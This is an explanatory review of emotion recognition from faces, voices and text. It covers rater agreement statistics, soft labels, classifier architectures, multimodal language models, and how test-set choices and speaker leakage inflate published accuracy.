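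Dropping clips that raters disagreed on makes classifiers look better. The organisers of a 2025 speech emotion competition left such clips out of the test set, according to an entrant's paper, *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) studies only the numerical scales, but it still uses only those MSP-Podcast clips whose raters had agreed on a category. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on IEMOCAP with ready-made classifiers in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*. When they kept only clips on which at least 70% of the raters agreed, F1, weighted by how common each emotion is, rose from 0.33 to 0.50 for the voice classifier and from 0.40 to 0.51 for the face classifier, but hardly changed for text. An assistant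 has to deal with the unclear clips too, so its scores are likely to be closer to the lower figures.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who use the same few labels will often agree by luck. Suppose two raters each call 60% of clips neutral and give 10% to each of four other emotions. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree on $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.40$ of the clips. Cohen's kappa removes this share:

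$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 70 of 100 clips, kappa is $(0.70 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) = 0.50$, so they achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa, which most of these datasets report, extends the idea to more than two raters by averaging over pairs.

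Vote counts make IEMOCAP's agreement score of 0.27 easier to picture. Larsen and colleagues found that all three raters agreed on only about 20% of clips, and that nearly 25% had no clear majority. In the remaining 55% or so, two of the three raters agreed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. Two raters picked at random would therefore give the same answer on roughly $0.20 + 0.55/3 = 38\%$ of clips.

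A published kappa also depends on which clips and categories the calculation includes. The original IEMOCAP paper gives 0.27 for all clips and 0.40 for those that received a label. It gives 0.48 if, in addition, happiness and excitement count as one category and fear, disgust and surprise as another. Later papers quote different figures. *Style Amnesia* (2025) quotes 0.27, *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* (2025) quotes 0.40, and *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) quotes 0.48. MELD's kappa of 0.43 is well above the lowest IEMOCAP figure but below the highest.

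The choice of recordings affects agreement just as much. Within MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.29 on the test set built without a search for emotional clips, and 0.51 on a test set with exactly 400 clips for each emotion. Busso and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the balance of emotions, but that set also excludes clips without an agreed label, which would raise agreement by itself. People talking to an assistant probably sound more like the speakers in the first set.

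Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, as the helpdesk study showed with its polite "thank you" messages. Six of the IEMOCAP actors later labelled their own improvised performances. They matched the majority label on 60% of clips, compared with 79% for the raters. The raters had an advantage because their own votes had produced that label, but a gap that large suggests that actors and raters often perceived different emotions.

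### What raters disagree about

An older experiment suggests that raters disagree partly because of the question they are usually asked. Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023), in *SeedBERT*, showed each of 500 clips from YouTube film reviews to five raters. Kappa was 0.74 when they asked the raters whether the speaker expressed any emotion, and 0.71 when they asked for all the emotions present. It fell to 0.41 when they asked which emotion was most present, which is the question that most datasets with a single category per clip depend on.

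One reviewer in the experiment praised some action scenes as "a lot better" than the "incoherent" ones in another director's films. Raters agreed that both happiness and anger or disgust were there, and disagreed about which was the main emotion. Asked to highlight the words behind their choice, those who chose happiness and those who chose anger marked different phrases. Those who chose anger and disgust marked the same phrase. So some disagreement arises because a clip expresses two emotions, and some because two emotion words fit the same expression. (With transcripts alone, the researchers had found poor agreement on every question, so they switched to video.)

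*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) looks for patterns in the individual answers behind three text datasets, one of which consists of 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The two most thorough readers of the novel gave the same emotion first for 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%. Their differences followed a pattern because the categories overlap. When one reader marked anger, the other marked disgust 2.4 times as often as usual.

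Raters also differ in how many labels they apply. GoEmotions, a large set of online comments, allows several labels per comment, and Öhman and colleagues compared each rater with others who had read the same comments. Half of the raters were within about 0.1 labels of the others' average, but one added nearly two extra labels per comment. After accounting for this, raters still drew the boundaries between particular emotions differently. For example, a rater might routinely label a comment with both joy and excitement but choose between sadness and grief.

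Abstention can also look like disagreement. The novel's third reader labelled only 184 passages and left the rest blank. If a blank counts as "no emotion", this reader's agreement with one of the others, measured as macro-F1, is 0.08. On the 184 labelled passages alone, it is 0.39. The higher figure may overstate agreement, because the two thorough readers also agreed better on those passages, which may have been easier. In GoEmotions, raters could mark a comment as very unclear. They did so in under 2% of answers overall, but individual raters' rates ranged from zero to 12.6%.

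Öhman and colleagues stress that these patterns describe how the answers differ but don't prove why. Still, the patterns suggest different remedies. Merging overlapping categories might help with anger and disgust, but it wouldn't help with a rater who skips most of the items.

Larsen and colleagues compared IEMOCAP's emotion categories with its ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, and found that the ratings varied considerably within each category. "Happy" clips, for instance, varied widely in arousal and dominance. The categories also lay closer together on the scales than psychological theory predicts. Larsen and colleagues conclude that categories leave out too much and that the field needs continuous scales.

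Their plots don't quantify the scatter, and some of it must be noise, since only two raters scored each clip on IEMOCAP's scales. But Busso and colleagues also found wide variation within categories in MSP-Podcast, where at least five people rate each clip. One example they give is cold and hot anger, which may call for different responses from an assistant. Scales don't eliminate disagreement, however. When Larsen and colleagues kept only the clips on which raters' scale scores were closest, the voice classifier's F1 fell from 0.33 to 0.29. This isn't quite a fair test of scales, since the classifier was predicting categories, but it shows that raters can agree on a clip's scores without its category being easier to predict.

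### One label or all the votes

A majority vote turns the five answers "surprise, happy, happy, neutral, happy" into "happy", the same label as if all five raters had chosen "happy". Researchers can instead keep the shares as the label, here 60% happy, 20% neutral and 20% surprise. They call this a soft label, and the single answer a hard label.

The choice changes what a classifier learns. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss,

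$$L = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k,$$

where $y_k$ is the label's share for emotion $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives it. Here are the losses for two possible outputs on this clip (lower is better):

| Output: happy, neutral, surprise | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.51 | 0.95 |

Training on hard labels rewards a classifier for being nearly certain about a clip even when the raters disagreed. Training on soft labels rewards it for reproducing the split in their votes, which matters for calibration. Soft labels also let researchers train on clips with tied votes.

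If a classifier is scored against the hard label, "neutral" is as wrong as "angry", although one rater in five chose neutral and nobody chose angry. Comparing the classifier's probabilities with the vote shares instead can give the two answers different scores.

Vote shares still lose information. In an example from Öhman and colleagues, one reader marks a passage as both fear and anticipation, another marks it as fear, and a third as no emotion. For another passage, two readers choose fear and the third chooses anticipation. The shares are identical, two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation, but only the first passage had a reader who thought the two emotions occurred together. Some researchers therefore model the raters individually. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) uses the answers of 1,998 MSP-Podcast raters as a starting point for finding similar raters in another dataset.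 IEMOCAP would be a poor starting point because it has only six raters for its categories.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that single labels have advantages, despite their own position. Researchers can compare systems using two decades of results on the same labels. A single category also translates easily into a rule, such as passing an angry caller to a human agent, and an assistant has to choose one response however the raters split. Öhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on single, or hard, labels sometimes had higher F1 scores than those trained on soft labels, although the soft-label classifiers gave probabilities closer to the spread of human answers.

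With so few raters, both kinds of label depend partly on who happened to be asked. Suppose 60% of all listeners would call a clip happy and 40% would call it neutral. A panel of three would choose "happy" 65% of the time and a panel of five 68%, so about a third of such clips would be labelled neutral. Soft labels from three single-choice votes can't equal 60%, because the only possible shares are 0, 33%, 67% and 100%. More raters would help in either case. If researchers publish every individual answer, as Busso and colleagues did for MSP-Podcast, anyone can compute hard or soft labels from them.

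## How the face, voice and text classifiers work

Once the clips have labels, a classifier learns to predict them from the recordings. For every channel, it converts the recording into numbers called features, condenses these into a summary of the clip, and computes a score for each emotion. In their survey, Luo and colleagues attribute typical failures to covered or turned faces in video, unfamiliar speakers and noise in voice recordings, and sarcasm in text.

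### The face

A face classifier first has to find the face. *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach* (Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical system. The software locates the face in each video frame and estimates the positions of 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the image so that every face is upright in a square of 224 by 224 pixels. These steps lost less than 1% of the data, but the participants were sitting in front of a webcam. The steps would presumably fail more often on video from a handheld phone in a dim room.

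Software can turn the aligned face into features by estimating which action units, the movements listed in FACS, are present. A person can check these estimates against the video. Alternatively, a convolutional neural network passes small filters over the image in many layers and learns from examples which pixel patterns matter. Palmero and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, kept its first 70 layers fixed, and retrained the last ten on faces. They added layers on top that output scores for neutral, happy and pensive. The participants hardly ever looked angry, sad or surprised, so there were too few examples for the network to learn those expressions.

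A three-second clip at 30 frames per second yields 90 estimates, which the system has to combine into one. If ten frames show a brief smile and score 0.9 for happiness, while the other 80 score 0.1, the average is only 0.19 and barely reflects the smile. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, but a single odd frame can then determine the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Emotion Recognition Through Dirichlet Parameterization* (Grzeczkowicz, Soriano and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to taking the maximum, in which a small network checks every fifth frame and passes only the one with the highest score for any emotion to the main classifier.

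Neither method preserves the order of the frames. Luo and colleagues point out that people use the timing of a smile's start, peak and end to tell a genuine smile from a posed one. Networks that process frames as a sequence can use this timing too. Palmero and colleagues still chose single frames, because a slow connection might drop frames from a sequence.

Speaking also moves the face. People press their lips together, drop the jaw and stretch the mouth to make sounds, and *Listen to Your Face* (2017) notes that these movements are themselves action units. When the user with the wrong train ticket says "perfect", the lips close for the "p", and a frame from that instant could be mistaken for the tightened lips of anger. Picking the frame with the strongest expression may make this mistake more likely. *Improving Speech Related Facial Action Unit Recognition by Audiovisual Information Fusion*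 (2017) adds that movements from speech and expression don't combine by simple addition, so software can't isolate a smile by subtracting the speech movements. Both papers use the sound to help identify the mouth movements.

Palmero and colleagues found that their system recognised expressions better, on average, when users were silent. In their data, about 89% of the frames labelled "pensive" came from segments in which the user was speaking, compared with 52% of the neutral frames. A network trained on these frames could therefore score well on "pensive" partly by detecting a moving mouth.

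A neutral face is rarely still during conversation. *Multimodal Emotion Coupling via Speech-to-Facial and Bodily Gestures in Dyadic Interaction* (2025) attributes this movement to articulation and the rhythm of turn-taking. The same study found that when two people talked over each other, anger came with less movement of the face and hands, and the remaining movement was mostly in the brow and forehead. A classifier that equates movement with intensity would underestimate this anger.

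Faces also differ at rest. Palmero and colleagues had raters watch each person for up to a minute before rating, to learn that person's baseline. A classifier that processes one frame at a time has no baseline, so it may label a naturally downturned mouth as sad.

Which emotions become harder to recognize depends on which part of the face is hidden. *Face Expression Recognition and Analysis* (2012), a survey, reports that covering the mouth reduces accuracy for anger, fear, happiness and sadness, while covering the eyes and brows reduces it for disgust and surprise. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) tested regions of the face separately, with broadly similar results. The mouth was most useful for neutral, happy and angry faces, and the eyes were useful for surprise.

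### The voice

Older voice classifiers use measurements that engineers chose by hand. Software measures pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the voice many times a second, then computes statistics such as the mean and the range. One standard set, eGeMAPS, describes a whole clip in 88 numbers. According to Luo and colleagues, many such measures were originally meant for speech recognition, so they only partly capture emotional cues such as a creaky or breathy voice.

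Newer systems mostly build on pretrained speech models. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared several, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, which works as follows:

1. The raw waveform passes through seven convolutional layers, which output a list of 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. A three-second clip becomes about 150 lists.
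2. A stack of transformer layers (24 in the large version) updates each list using information from the others, so that each moment reflects the sounds around it.
3. The system averages the lists into one.
4. Two small layers convert the average into arousal, dominance and valence.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the content of hidden stretches of speech, which requires no emotion labels, so the supply of material is almost unlimited. Wagner and colleagues' best model was pretrained on 63,000 hours of speech, then learned emotion from only 62 hours of labelled clips from MSP-Podcast. On other clips from that dataset, its agreement with the raters (the CCC, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 for arousal and 0.64 for valence. The same kind of network without pretraining scored 0.62 and 0.12, so pretraining improved valence far more than arousal.

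When Wagner and colleagues added non-speech human sounds as loud as the speaker, the CCC fell by 0.25 for arousal and 0.28 for valence. The sounds made almost no difference at a hundredth of that power. The models also did poorly on particular people. Even the best model scored poorly on all three scales for one of the 19 speakers with enough clips to compare.

Removing noise from the audio before classifying it doesn't reliably help. Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, ran clips from the sitcom dataset MELD through a noise-removal network. Of three speech models, each at its best layer, two scored lower on the cleaned clips and one scored slightly higher. Combei suspects that the network also removed non-verbal sounds that carry emotion.

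### Why the voice reveals arousal better than valence

Mean pitch can help separate excited speech from calm speech, but it is almost useless for telling anger from happiness. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed emotional speech in Chinese, German and English. Compared with neutral speech, mean pitch was 4.81 semitones higher in anger and 4.55 semitones higher in happiness. A voice that averages 200 Hz when neutral would rise to about 264 Hz in anger and 260 Hz in happiness, a difference well within the margin of error. Sadness was only 0.39 semitones above neutral, also within the margin of error.

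The pattern was weaker in some of the data. The English recordings showed no significant effect of emotion on mean pitch when analyzed separately, and all the German recordings came from a single actor.

Spontaneous speech gives a more direct comparison of the two scales. In *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026) trained small networks to predict listeners' ratings from different features. The table gives the CCC on 2,000 test clips, each rated by five listeners.

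| Features | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| 88 hand-built measures (eGeMAPS) | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Pretrained speech emotion model | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Both of these | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| All text features | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The speech model had no Finnish in its training data, so it could make little use of the words. It predicted arousal well and valence poorly. Valence predictions from text were slightly better but also weak. The best valence result, 0.43, came from combining text, sound and the listeners' own arousal ratings, which an assistant wouldn't have.

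### Words that speech models pick up

Wagner and colleagues' score of 0.64 for valence looks surprisingly high beside these results. Their model did this well partly because it used the speakers' words, although it was never given a transcript. When a speech synthesiser read podcast transcripts in a neutral voice, so that any emotion was in the wording, the model's valence estimates still agreed with the original ratings at 0.43. The figure was only 0.02 when they trained just the output layers and left the transformer layers as they were after pretraining, so the model had learned to use the wording during its emotion training.

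When Wagner and colleagues added a text model's features from the transcript to their best speech model, its valence score fell by 0.03. The same addition raised the score by 0.18 for a speech model pretrained on 128 languages, which had shown almost no sensitivity to the English wording.

In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, largely the same team (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) examined what the model had learned about language. They repeated the test with a different synthesiser and got 0.39 for valence, but only 0.04 for arousal and 0.05 for dominance. They also synthesised short sentences about air travel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave sentences with a negative word, such as "dreadful", a mean valence of 0.40, compared with 0.57 for neutral sentences and 0.69 for positive ones.

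Adding a negation lowered the model's valence estimate for positive sentences (to 0.51), neutral ones (to 0.45) and negative ones (to 0.37). A drop makes sense for positive sentences, but the estimate for negative ones should have risen, because "not dreadful" is milder than "dreadful". Only the drop for neutral sentences was statistically significant. In the podcast data, clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.14), and the model had probably learned this association instead of how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Words such as "really" and "somewhat" had hardly any effect.

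A voice model like this would probably raise its valence estimate for "great, that's just perfect" because of the wording, no matter how flatly it was spoken. A designer who added a voice classifier as an independent check on the transcript would then be counting "great" and "perfect" twice.

Later studies show that models can learn to use tone when the words don't convey the speaker's attitude. In *SpeechSense* (2026), which tests models on neutrally worded speech, the best audio model distinguished speakers' attitudes with 57% accuracy and the best text model with 27%. The audio models needed training on this material first, which improved some by as much as 50 percentage points. In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prosody separately from the words. Its features were more useful than raw pitch and energy, especially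 for emotion and other judgements that depend on longer stretches of speech. Changes in pitch over time may therefore carry some of the information that a single average pitch misses.

### Text

The simplest text classifiers look words up in a dictionary. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a thesis, describes dictionaries that give each word a score for valence, arousal and dominance. "Great" and "perfect" would both have high valence, so the average valence of the user's remark would be positive.

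Most current text classifiers use an encoder, a transformer that others have pretrained on large amounts of text. The encoder splits the transcript into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The classifier pools these lists, as a voice model does, and a final layer computes the scores. Developers fine-tune the encoder on labelled examples for a fixed set of emotions. The encoder that Grzeczkowicz and colleagues use has 82 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a home device.

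A developer can instead give a large language model the transcript and a list of emotions and prompt it to choose from the list. The developer can then change the list without retraining the model, but accuracy may be lower. Luo and colleagues list F1 scores on a set of Japanese posts of 66.2% for a fine-tuned encoder and 52.7% for ChatGPT-4o with a prompt. Those scores come from separate papers, and newer language models may do better.

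Both kinds of model can take in earlier turns of the conversation, which the developer places before the current one. If the input includes the request for Friday and the confirmation for Thursday, the model has the evidence it needs to recognise "great, that's just perfect" as sarcasm. This only works if the transcript is accurate. If the speech recogniser had turned "Friday" into "Thursday", that error would have caused the wrong booking and also removed the evidence of it, because the transcript would show a correct booking followed by praise.

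Transcription errors can make a text classifier perform much worse. On MELD, Combei's text classifier had an F1 score (weighted by how common each emotion is) of 60.9% with human transcripts and 51.7% with automatic ones. The automatic version was still slightly better than Combei's best classifier for sound alone (51.5% against 49.3% on the final test), but MELD's dialogue comes from a sitcom, whose writers put a lot of emotion into the words, so the ranking may differ for everyday speech.

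How much a transcription error matters depends on which words it affects. The speech recogniser that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used got about a third of the words wrong, but its transcripts were still good enough to yield a valence score of 0.39. Even a correct transcript of casual speech can be difficult for a text model to process. Lahtinen and colleagues found that rewriting colloquial Finnish transcripts in standard language slightly improved the text-only valence estimates.

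### From scores to probabilities

A classifier that chooses among named emotions ends with one score for each, and softmax, the formula applied earlier to the remark about the train, turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 2 for happy, 1 for neutral and 0 for angry. With $e$ at about 2.718, the exponentials add up to

$$e^2 + e^1 + e^0 = 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107,$$

which gives

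$$p_{\text{happy}} = \frac{7.389}{11.107} = 0.665, \qquad p_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{2.718}{11.107} = 0.245, \qquad p_{\text{angry}} = \frac{1}{11.107} = 0.090.$$

Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 3, 2 and 1, even if they are low because none of the three emotions fits. If the user is embarrassed, or the tablet has fallen over and the camera shows only the ceiling, the classifier still has to divide 100% among happy, neutral and angry. A high probability therefore means that one option fits better than the others, but all of them may fit badly. Adding an "other" option helps only if the training data contained suitable examples of it.

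Grzeczkowicz and colleagues work with the scores before softmax because, they argue, softmax discards information about the size of the scores that is useful for judging how uncertain a model is. But standard training optimizes only the probabilities, so nothing guarantees that the scores will be low when the input is unfamiliar.

Models that estimate valence, arousal and dominance usually output the three numbers directly, without a softmax. This means they don't have to fit every emotion into a fixed set of categories, but like classifiers, they still produce an output when the image contains no face.

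### How a multimodal language model processes a clip

A multimodal language model handles all three channels in one network. Wu and colleagues built UEmo-D1 by adapting the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model. One encoder divides video frames into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers, and another does the same for short stretches of sound. These lists are the same length as those for the words of the transcript, so the language model can process everything as a single sequence of tokens. The representation of "perfect" can then draw on the flat pitch and the tight smile. If video or sound is missing, the system leaves those tokens out.

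The sequence also contains an instruction and the possible answers, each labeled with a letter, such as A for happy and B for neutral. A language model normally scores every token in its vocabulary and then outputs one of them. UEmo-D1 applies softmax only to the scores of the listed letters and picks the most probable letter, so it answers in one step and always chooses a listed answer.

Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but when Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in models that allow both, immediate answers were more accurate in most cases. On voice clips, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 54% when it answered at once and 28% when it reasoned first. Emotion-LLaMA did better on average when it reasoned first (42%, compared with 35%). The form of the question matters too. Nano-EmoX, which had done well in its developers' own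 tests, did badly when Wu and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and shuffled the options.

Converting speech into tokens can preserve the tone of voice. Wu and colleagues left the sound encoder unchanged and trained only a small set of parameters added to the language part of the model. Training on voice clips alone raised accuracy on voice from 47.0% to 73.7%, so the encoder's output must already have contained much of the necessary information. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a system that represents speech as mixtures of ordinary text tokens. A simple classifier that received only counts of the selected tokens identified the emotion 63% of the time, while always guessing the most common emotion would have been right 24% of the time. The tokens were mostly unrelated word pieces, and almost none named an emotion.

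The language model may not use this information. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared models on utterances spoken in seven styles. For 31% of the utterances, Qwen2-Audio described the tone the same way in all seven versions, while the newer Qwen2.5-Omni did so for under 1%. A model whose answers change with the voice can still be wrong. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), most models scored below 30% from the sound alone when the wording was neutral.

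Training on complete clips may not fix this. When Wu and colleagues left the voice-only clips out of UEmo-D1's training data, its accuracy on voice fell from 72.8% to 45.3%, slightly below that of the model they started from. The remaining data still included conversations with sound, but the model could also use faces and words in those, and it apparently learned little about the voice.

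## How accuracy is tested, and how it falls in new settings

Developers measure accuracy on clips that they held back from training, and the result depends heavily on how much those clips resemble the training clips. Here are five ways to choose them, roughly from the easiest for the system to the hardest:

1. **Random split.** The developer shuffles all the clips and holds back, say, 20% of them. Most speakers then have clips in both training and test.
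2. **Split by speaker.** Nobody who speaks in the test clips also speaks in the training clips.
3. **Official test set.** The dataset's publishers fix the test clips, so that every team faces the same ones. Some publishers keep the labels secret, which stops teams from adjusting their systems to the test.
4. **Another dataset.** The system learns from one collection and faces another, with different people, microphones and raters.
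5. **People in actual use.** The test clips come from people who are using the product for their own purposes.

The user with the wrong train ticket belongs in the last group, but most published scores come from the first three.

### Speakers who appear in both training and test

Suppose speaker A's voice averages 120 Hz when neutral and 160 Hz when angry, and speaker B's averages 160 Hz when neutral and 210 Hz when angry. A voice at 160 Hz is then angry if it is A's and neutral if it is B's. A classifier trained on clips of both speakers can learn to tell them apart and label both cases correctly, but it can't tell from pitch alone whether a new speaker at 160 Hz is angry or neutral.

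In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) took seven voice classifiers from five published papers and trained each one twice on each of three collections of acted speech, once with a random split and once with a split by speaker. Accuracy was lower with the split by speaker in all 21 comparisons, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. They also tested one classifier, EmoFormer, on a larger collection, EARS. In the table, guessing would score 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the others.

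| Classifier | Dataset (speakers) | Random split | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 | EMO-DB (10) | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 | RAVDESS (24) | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 | SAVEE (4) | 84.4% | 58.8% |
| EmoFormer | EARS (107) | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Small convolutional network | SAVEE (4) | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu overstate their case when they conclude that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. Every actor in these collections performs every emotion, so the speaker's identity alone doesn't reveal the emotion. It helps only when combined with information about how that person sounds when angry or sad.

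Two other things add to the drop. Some of the original papers made altered copies of their recordings, for example at a different pitch, before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test set contained near-duplicates of training clips. The classifiers from those papers lost 29 to 63 points, while the rest lost 7 to 31. Holding out speakers also leaves fewer voices to learn from, which matters most in a dataset with only four speakers. The pretrained classifier, which used no altered copies, still lost 14 points on RAVDESS, and a user would get the lower accuracy.

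In its developers' tests, the pretrained classifier scored 75.7% on new RAVDESS speakers, and 84.3% after each speaker's sound measurements were adjusted by that speaker's own averages. Baah-Mensah and Owusu class this adjustment as a leak because it uses the test recordings. But it might be legitimate in a product, since it needs no emotion labels and an assistant that has talked to someone for a week could compute the same averages. The 84.3% is therefore a fair guide to performance with a familiar user, and the 75.7% to performance with a stranger.

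The face reveals a speaker's identity at least as much as the voice does, and the words reveal little. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2018) tested each channel on IEMOCAP with and without speakers who appeared in both the training and test data. Without shared speakers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.8% for the face, from 66.2% to 51.5% for the voice, and from 67.9% to 65.1% for text.

Random splits are still common. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) cites a count showing that half of previous IEMOCAP studies used one. It also points out a less obvious leak. Because people interrupt each other in conversation, a clip of one speaker often contains the other's voice, so a clean test has to keep both partners on the same side of the split. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (2023) warns that results from random splits aren't comparable with results on new speakers, although both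 may appear in the same table.

The leak is worse when the label describes the person instead of the clip. In a depression dataset, all of a person's clips share one label, so a system can label a test clip correctly just by recognising a voice from the training data. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) found much higher accuracy when the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. With voice features that hardly identified the speaker, accuracy was 62% to 67%.

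Sentences can also leak from training data into test data. Actors usually read the same few lines in every emotion, so a classifier can learn what each line sounds like when spoken angrily. An assistant's users have new voices and say new sentences. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, found that classifiers were less accurate on new sentences than on new speakers. Accuracy was slightly lower on new sentences from familiar speakers than on new sentences from new speakers, which they call surprising.

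### The 2025 challenge on natural speech

The best recent official test for the voice was a competition at the Interspeech 2025 conference, which 93 teams entered (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). Teams trained their models on spontaneous speech from MSP-Podcast, and the organisers tested the models on other speakers. According to *MATER* (2025), one of the entries, the training set had 84,260 clips from 2,112 speakers. The test set had 3,200 clips divided equally among eight emotions, so guessing would score 12.5%.

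*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) won the category task with an accuracy of 43.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.432. The system combines 14 models, most of which take in both the sound and an automatic transcript. Its macro-F1 was 0.472 on clips that the team had set aside from the data it was given, and fell four points on the official test. Much simpler systems came close, including the single system in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025), which scored just above 0.4 and beat more than 95% of the submissions.

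The raters often disagreed about a clip, so an accuracy of 43% doesn't mean that the winner was wrong about the speakers' feelings 57% of the time. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues gained more from using the raters' individual votes than from any other part of their design that they tested. When they trained on single labels instead, the average macro-F1 of four of their models fell from 0.421 to 0.389.

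The equal mix of emotions also differs from everyday speech, where most clips are neutral. Even if a system recognised each emotion as well as it did in the test, its overall accuracy in use would be different and would depend mainly on how well it recognises neutral speech.

Newer models don't necessarily score higher. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained 43 voice models from the past 15 years to recognize four emotions in the MSP-Podcast dataset. They measured unweighted average recall, the share of each emotion's clips that a model identifies correctly, averaged across the emotions. Guessing would score 0.25. Scores barely correlated with publication year (0.05), but this understates progress because all the models were trained with the same settings, and several newer ones failed to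 learn anything with them. After the team tried more settings on the five best models, the top score was 0.65.

### One model on 41 test sets

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across channels, testing UEmo-D1 and twelve other models on 41 test sets grouped into six tasks. The table compares UEmo-D1 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the best average among the other models. The last column shows UEmo-D1's results when it was trained without data for that row's task but with data for the other five.

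| Task (accuracy) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | UEmo-D1 | UEmo-D1 without training on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a face | 51.5% | 66.8% | 30.2% |
| Emotion in a voice | 53.9% | 72.8% | 45.3% |
| Emotion of a speaker, from all three channels | 67.8% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| Reaction that a picture evokes in viewers | 65.2% | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Sentiment of posts with images | 63.6% | 81.8% | 60.7% |
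| Humour, sarcasm and intentions | 72.0% | 81.5% | 60.8% |
| Average | 62.3% | 75.6% | 54.2% |

Only the first three tasks involve estimating a person's emotion from the face, voice or speech. On those three, the averages are lower, at 72.4% for UEmo-D1 and 57.7% for Gemini.

Most of UEmo-D1's lead comes from its training data, as the last column shows. It was trained on other clips from the same datasets that supplied all the face, voice and speaker tests, so it had learned their recording conditions and their raters' habits. When face data was left out of training, its accuracy on faces fell to 30.2%, below the 34.5% of the general model that Wu and colleagues started from. Across the six tasks, the versions trained without the relevant data averaged 54.2%, practically the same as the starting model's 54.1%, and each did worse than Gemini on the task it had missed. Training on nearly a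 million examples of emotional material therefore brought almost no improvement, on average, on a task that was missing from them.

This is a harsher test than switching to another dataset, because the model has had no training on the task. In a milder version for pictures, three of the collections, Abstract, ArtPhoto and UnbiasedEmo, had no counterpart in the training data. UEmo-D1 didn't score highest on any of them. On the abstract paintings, it scored 34.1%, compared with 43.2% for the best competitor.

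Wu and colleagues guarded against the leaks described above. They used different actors for training and testing in the two acted voice collections, RAVDESS and CREMA-D, and removed training clips that came from the same dialogues or videos as test clips. The scores are therefore respectable for new speakers in familiar datasets.

The 77.6% figure for speakers is easier to reach than it looks, although it seems closest to what an assistant needs. Six of the ten test sets behind it consist of yes-or-no questions about YouTube monologues, such as whether the speaker shows fear. On the fear question, ten models all scored between 82% and 90%, probably because fear is rare and "no" is usually right. UEmo-D1's macro-F1 for the whole task was only 62.7%. Only two of the ten sets contain dialogue, both from the sitcom *Friends*. With seven emotions to choose from, UEmo-D1 got 68.8% of those clips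 right and Gemini 50.6%.

Labels can affect scores as much as models do. The face test sets FER2013 and FERPlus draw on the same collection of photographs, but crowd workers relabelled them for FERPlus. All ten models that Wu and colleagues compared in detail scored higher on FERPlus. UEmo-D1, for example, scored 82.8% on FERPlus and 63.0% on FER2013.

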